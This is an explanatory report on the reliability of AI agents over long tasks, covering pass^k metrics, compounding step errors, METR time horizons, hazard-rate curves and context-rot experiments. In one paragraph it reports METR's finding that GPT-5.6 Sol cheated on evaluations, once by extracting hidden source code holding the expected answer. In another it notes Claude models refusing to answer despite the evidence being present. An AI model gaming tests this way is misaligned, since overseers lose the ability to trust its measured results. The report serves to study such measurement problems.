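# How Task Scope and Context Breadth Affect the Reliability of AI Agents on Long Tasks

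## The agent loop, and what grows when a task gets longer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it reports that the task is finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep accounts. How well an agent does a job depends partly on the model and partly on the assignment. This report examines two features of the assignment, task scope and context breadth. Task scope is how much an agent has to do, and is allowed to do, in one go: the number of steps, the range of goals and the systems it can touch. Context breadth is how much material, relevant or not, the model receives while it works.

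Both matter for safety because people now leave agents alone for long stretches, and a mistake that nobody reviews stays in the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described coding agents that worked on their own for several hours. According to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, though they also interrupted it more often. Runs that long are still the exception, and the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds.

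### How the loop runs

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to open a file or send an email. The harness is ordinary software that sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and passes back the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool the model may use, a note on which folders it may write to and, at the end, the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the model generates new tokens from them. The loop ends if the new tokens form a message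 to the user. If they form a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

A step is one action or operation in this process that later ones may depend on. The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each choice can draw only on the context and what the model learned in training. This is why the harness resends the history with every call, and why the history keeps growing.

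The context cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the largest context it accepts, counted in tokens. Tool descriptions and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before it acts, take up room in the window, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Current Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. Long runs can fill even that, and a harness may then replace the history with a summary (compaction) or hand part of the job to a separate model run with its own context (a subagent).

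The user usually wants the work product, which is the file, code or record that the agent has been changing, more than the closing message. The message can also be wrong about the work product. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but what counts is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile 200 supplier invoices with its ledger, the record of what the company owes and has paid. For each invoice, the agent opens the document, looks up the purchase order (the company's original order, with item, quantity and price), looks up the delivery record, finds the ledger entry, and writes a verdict in a spreadsheet, which is the work product. The verdict is either "match" or a description of the discrepancy for a person to look into. The whole task takes 1,000 steps,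 five for each invoice.

The task is realistic. The catalogue of business agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes one that matches invoices to purchase orders within set tolerances, taking earlier invoices into account. Researchers have built tests around similar work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI models build an invoice reviewer, which is then tested on 60 invoices. The scoring gives the share of bad invoices caught as much weight as overall accuracy, because missing a bad invoice is the expensive error. *FinBalance* (2026) uses bundles of accounting documents with clean text and exact answers, on the reasoning that if a model cannot reconcile those, it is unlikely to handle the messier documents in a real office.

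Suppose each step adds about 400 tokens to the context, roughly a page. By the last invoice, the context holds 400,000 tokens. A task like this one can be "long" in at least four different ways, and each can grow while the others stay the same.

One thing that can grow with a longer task is the number of dependent steps. If the agent judges each invoice separately, each verdict depends on five steps, and a mistake on invoice 12 doesn't affect invoice 13. If the agent must also carry a running total of what the company owes from one invoice to the next, the number of steps is the same, but the final figure depends on all thousand of them. This can happen even when the context is small. A harness could clear everything except the running total after each invoice, so that the model never sees more than a few pages at once, and the chain would still be a thousand steps long.

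The number of tokens can grow without any such chain. A single invoice for a building project might run to 300 pages, with every line needing to be checked. At 400 tokens a page, that is 120,000 tokens of relevant input, which the agent might read in one step.

Irrelevant material is harder to identify because what is relevant changes as the work goes on. When the agent reaches invoice 200, the pages on the first 199 don't help it judge that invoice, but a harness that only adds to the context will have kept them all. Irrelevant material can also come from outside, for instance when a search of the ledger returns last year's entries along with this year's. The model is more likely to mistake last year's invoice from the same supplier, for nearly the same amount, for the current one than it is to mistake the office holiday calendar for an invoice. Material that resembles what the model needs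 but does not help is called a distractor.

The set of systems the agent may change can also grow. With the same steps and context, the agent might be allowed to correct the ledger, write to suppliers and release payments. If it misreads €1,540 as €15,400 when it has access only to the spreadsheet, it produces a wrong cell that a bookkeeper may notice. If it can release payments, it overpays a supplier by nearly €14,000. The wider access makes the misreading more expensive but no more likely.

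Task scope includes dependent steps and changeable systems, while context breadth includes tokens and irrelevant material. These dimensions can be only loosely related, as the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. The travel-booking tasks need the most actions, 8.8 on average, and involve 8 company systems. The tasks for a consulting firm's support desk involve 18 systems but need only 5.8 actions on average.

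In everyday use, though, most of these things rise together. Each extra invoice adds steps and tokens, and the previous invoice becomes clutter in the context. If an agent does worse on 200 invoices than on 20, any of the three could be the cause. The comparison alone cannot show which, so separating them takes experiments that hold some of them fixed.

Time is a poor measure of any of them. A bookkeeper who spent five minutes on each invoice would need about 17 hours for the batch, and many tests of agents measure task length by this kind of human working time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) sorts tasks by human time, from under five minutes to over two hours, but records the expected number of tool calls separately because a pilot showed that the two can diverge. Elapsed time also differs from working time. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes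 an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It works in short bursts, separated by waits of two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods to arrive, so the task takes more than three weeks but may involve fairly few steps.

### Capability and reliability

Models generate text partly at random, so an agent given the same 200 invoices twice may get every verdict right on one run and not on the next. The question "can the agent do it?" is therefore ambiguous. It could be about capability, which is whether the agent can succeed at the task at all, or reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds when the task is repeated.

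Two measures capture the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose the agent gets the whole batch of invoices right 80% of the time, and the company runs it four times. The chance of at least one perfect run is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, while the chance of four perfect runs is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, and the gap between them widens with each further attempt.

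Which measure matters depends on whether failed attempts can be identified and discarded. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with programming, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works and the programmer can discard the rest. An accounts department rarely has a quick way to tell a correct reconciliation from an incorrect one, and if each attempt releases payments, it can't discard the failures. A company that runs the agent every month needs every run to be correct, which is what pass^k measures.

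In practice p is unknown, so testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 16 successes in 20 runs and k = 4, that share is 1,820 out of 4,845 groups, or 38%. This is slightly lower than the 41% obtained by raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, a method that overestimates pass^k on average.

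Published scores also average over many tasks, so applying the formula to the average can be misleading. If an agent always succeeds at half the tasks in a test and always fails at the other half, its pass@1 and pass^20 are both 50%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has the same pass@1, but its pass^20 is about one in a million. Real agents fall in between. Li and colleagues ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%, which means it got nearly half the tasks right every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was not far behind on pass@1, at 51.7%. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% every time.

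*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines "reliability" more broadly, to include how well an agent withstands small changes in its instructions or tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. It also scores consistency separately from success, using (2p − 1)² for each task, so an agent that always fails a task gets the same perfect 1 as an agent that always succeeds. Consistency is useful even in failure because it makes errors easier to work around. If an agent gets the same 40 invoices wrong every month, the bookkeeper can learn which ones they are and do them herself. If it gets a different 40 wrong each month, its success rate is the same, but she has to check all 200.

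## How small error rates add up over many steps

When the agent in the invoice example carries a running total from one invoice to the next, the final figure depends on all 1,000 steps. A simple model shows how likely that figure is to be right. Suppose the agent performs each step correctly with probability p (its step accuracy), that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

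success over n steps = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would do so 37% of the time.

The formula also works in reverse. Setting p^n equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
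|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The table shows that an agent that makes one mistake in 100 steps has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and a company that needs 99% success can trust it with only a single step. However, a small improvement in step accuracy lets an agent do much longer tasks. An agent with 99.9% accuracy would look about as good as one with 99% on a test of single steps, but it makes a tenth of the errors, so it can do tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, the task length an agent can manage is inversely proportional to its error rate.

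The model's assumptions are all doubtful. Some steps are harder than others, step accuracy may fall during a run, and agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Repair is easier in some work than in others, because a program crash is easier to notice than a misread number on an invoice.

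The agent may judge each invoice separately, in which case the formula applies to only five steps at a time. At 99% accuracy per step, each verdict is right about 95% of the time, so about 10 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. The bookkeeper can still use most of the spreadsheet, unlike a total that depends on every step being right.

### METR's time horizon

Researchers can seldom score every step of a realistic job, so they usually score whole tasks and compare success on short ones and long ones. The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times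 as the task's length. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human working time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% success rate, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at only a little over an hour.

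A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so the horizon is not equivalent to 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR also counts only work that can't easily be divided into independent pieces. Processing 200 separate invoices would take a bookkeeper 17 hours, but under this rule it is a five-minute task done 200 times.

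METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was roughly five times shorter. METR later enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. If the number of steps rises in proportion to human time, a simple interpretation based on p^n is that the error rate per step has been halving at the same pace.

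Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. An invoice agent that must click through an accounting program could therefore do far worse than one that can query the ledger directly.

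### Where the measurements stand

METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the best agents reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for just five of those, and none is longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Near that limit, the horizon estimate depends as much on the curve's shape as on the agent's performance. In its March analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public also lowered the estimate, to about 7 hours.

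When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

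That month METR (2026) also ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. The model still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and METR judged it unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), extends the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Capabilities were still growing exponentially on some tasks, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

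Success rates in ordinary work are lower than the test results suggest. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That average covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

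Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with METR-style horizons at 80% success. By converting scores on a general capability index, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The size of the gap depends on that conversion, which is not a METR measurement, and some of the jobs employees give to agents may be impossible for anyone. But METR's own findings would predict a gap in this direction. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks are used.

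### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

A company deciding what to delegate needs to know how long a task an AI agent can complete with 99% success, but METR reports lengths only for 50% and 80%. Estimating the 99% length from those figures requires an assumption about how the risk of failure changes during a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In the p^n model, this rate is the same at every step, so the chance of success falls exponentially, halving each time the task grows by a fixed length.

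Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed in 2025 that AI agents behave roughly like this. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. The change of mind is the subject of Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve is

success at length t = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in the simpler model. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for the humans. The estimates persuaded Ord because they were below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. The better fit alone did not persuade him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

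The difference shows up when the formula is worked for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Length at 99% success | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | under half a second |

An agent with a falling hazard rate succeeds more often on very long tasks, and less often on short ones, than the constant-hazard model predicts. With k = 0.6, it completes a 40-hour task three times as often as predicted, but it fails a one-hour task 16% of the time instead of the predicted 7%.

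Other figures also differ from what a constant hazard rate predicts. Under a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found roughly a fifth. The gap is wider in OpenAI's internal data, where agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to three hours. Their 80% horizon should then be 40 minutes to an hour, but Naam's comparison implies 12 minutes.

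Hamilton found that k changed little as models improved. Instead, the hazard rate fell by the same proportion at every point in a task. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon, but from a much lower starting point. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 1,160 times the 99% horizon, so an agent would need a 50% horizon of 1,160 hours, or 29 working weeks, to be 99% reliable on one-hour tasks. Reaching that from a 50% horizon of 10 hours would take about seven doublings, or two and a half years at 131 days per doubling.

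That forecast deserves little weight because the data barely constrain the 99% end of the curve. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The two did about equally well when METR tested several curves by predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain". The last column of the table is another reason for caution about any of these curves at the short end, because it puts the 99% horizon of skilled professionals at only half a second, which is hard to believe.

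Measuring the 99% horizon directly would settle the question, but METR explains that this would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result, since a perfect agent would score only 99% if one task in 100 had a wrong answer key.

### Length and difficulty

A hazard rate estimated from METR's data mixes the risk of working longer with the risk of facing a harder problem, because METR compares success on different tasks and does not observe when an agent goes wrong. A programmer might spend four hours making the same routine change in 60 files, or four hours hunting for one obscure bug. Both count as four-hour tasks, but the first takes that long because there is a lot of work and the second because the problem is hard.

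*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The nearly flat range is hard to reconcile with the p^n model if human time represents the number of steps, because a 30-minute task should then contain about 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one.

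The human times are also rough. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon.

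Variation in difficulty can produce a falling hazard rate by itself. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a constant 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. Someone who cannot tell them apart will see the agent succeed at about 75% of one-hour tasks, 45% of ten-hour tasks and almost the same share of eleven-hour tasks. The apparent hazard rate falls from about 25% in the first hour to 1% in the eleventh because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the tenth hour, not because it has become more careful.

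METR's results for GPT-5 largely fit this pattern. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed in all of six attempts on only about one task in 64. Whether GPT-5 would complete a two-hour task therefore depended mostly on which task it was. The same seems to hold inside OpenAI, where the success rate ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

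A k below 1 is therefore weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same curve. The effect is still possible, since an agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools may have less left to get wrong. The lower k for humans is also ambiguous. People could be better at recovering from mistakes, but METR's professionals differ in what they know, and pooling experts with people who lack the relevant knowledge would also lower k. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the number of steps while keeping the difficulty of each step fixed. The answer affects whether dividing a task into smaller ones helps.

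### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

METR's 50% horizon measures how much an agent can do about half the time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton asked whether agents have also become more reliable, in their broad sense of the term. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent handles customers' bookings and refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

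Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness turned off where the settings allowed. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness to the changes, and how well each agent's confidence matched its results.

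Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, but the reliability score improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to how the request was worded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which a person would need to know to decide what to check. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem and does not always choose the same one.

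A flat consistency score can hide a large improvement in what a user would call reliability, because the team designed its measures to be independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task has a consistency score of (2 × 0.2 − 1)², or 0.36. If its success rate rises to 80%, it still scores 0.36, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row has risen from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3. The newest agents may therefore fail less often than the old ones despite similar consistency scores. The findings on rewording and on recognizing wrong answers do not have this problem, and they matter more for an agent that works unsupervised.

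Recent models also broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common kind across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

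## How longer inputs and irrelevant material lower accuracy

The p^n model assumes that an agent is as accurate at step 1,000 as at step 1. In the invoice task, however, the context grows to 400,000 tokens over those steps, and language models generally make more mistakes when their input is longer, even if the question stays the same. This fall in accuracy is usually called context rot, and even a small amount can matter. If an agent's error rate rose steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 0.3% at the last, its chance of finishing without an error would be about 14%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

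A long context can lower accuracy because of its length or because it contains distractors, such as last year's invoice from a supplier when the task needs this year's. Researchers build artificial tests to separate the two causes.

### How attention works

Language models combine information from different parts of the context through a mechanism called attention. When a model processes a token, it computes a score for that token and for every token before it. Training shapes these scores so that useful tokens tend to get higher ones. The model then converts the scores into weights:

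weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Here s_i is the score of token i, and n is the number of tokens. The weights add up to one. The model uses them to take a weighted average of the information at each token. It repeats this process many times in each layer, with different scores.

Because the weights add up to one, every extra token takes a little weight from the rest. Suppose the agent is checking an invoice and needs one token from the purchase order, the quantity. If that token scores 10 points higher than each of the others, it gets e^10, or about 22,000, times as much weight as any one of them. The formula shows what happens as the others multiply:

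| Tokens in the context | Weight on the needed token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 400,000 | 5% |

A distractor has the same effect with far fewer tokens. If last year's purchase order contains a quantity that scores as high as the right one, that single token takes as much weight as 22,000 ordinary tokens. The right quantity can then get at most half the weight, however short the context is.

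The formula describes how attention works, but the idea that this dilution causes context rot is a conjecture. A model could avoid most of the dilution by learning to separate scores more widely. With a lead of 15 points instead of 10, the needed token would keep 89% of the weight among 400,000 tokens. Another conjecture is that the distance between tokens contributes to context rot. Attention scores also depend on how far apart two tokens are, and a model trained mostly on shorter texts has had little practice connecting tokens tens of thousands of positions apart.

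### Tests that lengthen the input

For years the usual test of long inputs was the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model about it. By 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores. But the question and the needle usually share key words, which a model can match to find the answer. RULER, a test from 2024, added harder tasks, such as tracking the values of variables and answering questions from several documents. NoLiMa, from 2025, removed the shared words. For example, the model must work out which character has been to Helsinki from a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. Models did much worse on NoLiMa, though most of its questions also require outside knowledge, in this case that the museum is in Helsinki.

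*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks meant to be equally hard at every input length. The models did worse on longer inputs in every experiment. All three researchers work at Chroma, which makes software for finding relevant documents to give to a model. Chroma benefits if long contexts work badly, but it published the code so that others can repeat the tests. The study presents most of its accuracy results as charts, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its exact size.

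One experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. It used eight needles that all answered the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", some in similar words and some in quite different ones. Each needle was hidden at 11 positions in collections of essays of eight total lengths, and the test was repeated with a second question and research papers. The question and needle stayed the same while the amount of surrounding text changed. In short texts, the better models could find even the needles that least resembled the question, so these were not too hard in themselves. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the ones with similar wording.

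This matters for agents because the user rarely knows the wording of the document that contains the answer. For example, a bookkeeper might ask whether a delivery was short when the delivery record says "2 pallets to follow".

The position of the needle made no notable difference. This differs from the "lost in the middle" effect that Liu and colleagues described in 2024, in which models used evidence worst when it was near the middle of the input.

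Hong and colleagues also used a more realistic task, answering questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. They gave each model the same 306 questions with either the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap.

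The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when the evidence seemed unclear. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. The experiment shows how much accuracy a company might lose by giving a model everything it has on file, but it can't isolate the cause, because the full history was longer, contained some distractors and required the model to find the relevant parts as well as reason about them.

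In the simplest task, models copied a text made of one word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as one "apples" among thousands of "apple". The researchers tested seven pairs of words, with 1,090 combinations of text length and odd-word position for each pair, and scored each copy by how closely it matched the original. All the models did worse as the text grew. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early. Some long copies were unrelated to the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced strings of fragments, and Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

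The instruction was the same at every length, but a 10,000-word copy has 400 times as many words to get right as a 25-word one. As in the p^n model, a longer copy would be more likely to contain an error even if length had no effect on accuracy at each word, so the copying results reflect both context rot and the accumulation of errors.

### Whether length hurts when nothing distracts

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of input length. They started with short problems that models usually solve, covering school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. They also created a very easy task, adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, then inserted filler between them. They kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the input,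 where models find it most easily.

In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check whether it could still find the evidence. When essays were added as filler to bring the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. An agent might therefore quote a line from a 300-page invoice correctly and still get the sum wrong.

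A perfect recitation shows that the model can find the text when that is its only task. The model worked on the problem in a separate run, so the recitation doesn't show that it used the text properly there. The paper's title slightly overstates this evidence.

The next filler was blank space, which contains nothing to mislead the model. One problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 space tokens and the question. The model calculated that x2 was 100, then said it could not find x3 because x2 was unknown. With 30,000 space tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 48% on the task of adding the three numbers and by 7% on school mathematics.

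The researchers then removed the filler from the calculation altogether. They masked it, which sets its attention weight to zero. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, exactly as in the short version, but with a gap in position between them. Accuracy still fell for both Llama and Mistral-7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral:

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
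|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distance between the remaining tokens can explain these losses, but dilution cannot, because the masked tokens took no attention weight from the others. Du and colleagues suggest that the models became biased towards certain positions during training. Masking may also exaggerate the effect, because ordinary text never has an empty gap of 30,000 positions. Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked filler but only 19.4 with spaces, which is odd if the filler itself does harm.

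Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the researchers put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stood right next to the question. Distance therefore can't be the only cause of the drop. The spaces were unmasked in this test and could take attention weight, so dilution could still have played a part. Because the masking test rules out dilution as the only cause, distance and dilution probably both contribute.

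Extra tokens can take attention weight from the relevant tokens or push them farther apart. No experiment in the paper removed both effects at once by masking filler placed before the evidence. The result would probably be uninteresting, because Llama and Mistral represent position by the distance between tokens, and their calculations would be almost the same as for the short problem. "Length alone" therefore seems to mean one or the other of these effects.

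Larger commercial models generally lost much less. With 30,000 space tokens, GPT-4o still added the three numbers correctly every time and lost 7 points in school mathematics, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6. One Claude model lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, far more than either of the others. Claude's figures may be unreliable, because its results for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also did not test whether the commercial models could recite the evidence, partly because these models sometimes refused. The best evidence that length lowers accuracy even without distracting material comes from two small models released in 2024.

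Another test suggests that long inputs make information harder to use as well as harder to find. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised its accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral had to find the evidence either way, so much of the original loss in accuracy must have come from solving the problem with the long text still present.

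### Distractors as a separate cause

Irrelevant material can lower accuracy even when the input is short. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. The problems were still only a few sentences long, but the models of the time solved fewer of them.

Hong and colleagues tested distractors at many input lengths. The question asked for a classmate's best tip, and the needle, chosen because models found it easily, said the tip was to write every week. The researchers also wrote four distractors, which were sentences that nearly answered the question. One gave a college professor's best tip, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. The question and needle stayed the same, and at each length the team compared inputs with none, one or all four of the distractors.

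A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors did more harm as the input got longer. When all four were present, two of them accounted for most of the models' wrong answers.

The models also failed in different ways. Claude models invented the fewest answers, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often said that they could find no answer. GPT models most often gave confident wrong answers. An accuracy score counts both as failures, but an accounts department would much prefer an agent that reports it can't find a purchase order, because the bookkeeper then knows to look for it. She may never look if the agent matches the invoice to last year's order and marks it "match".

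Text on the same topic as the needle is not necessarily a distractor. In a haystack of essays, models found a needle about research papers more easily than one about writing, presumably because the first stood out. In a haystack of research papers, the topic of the needle made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues consider two topics too few to support a general conclusion.

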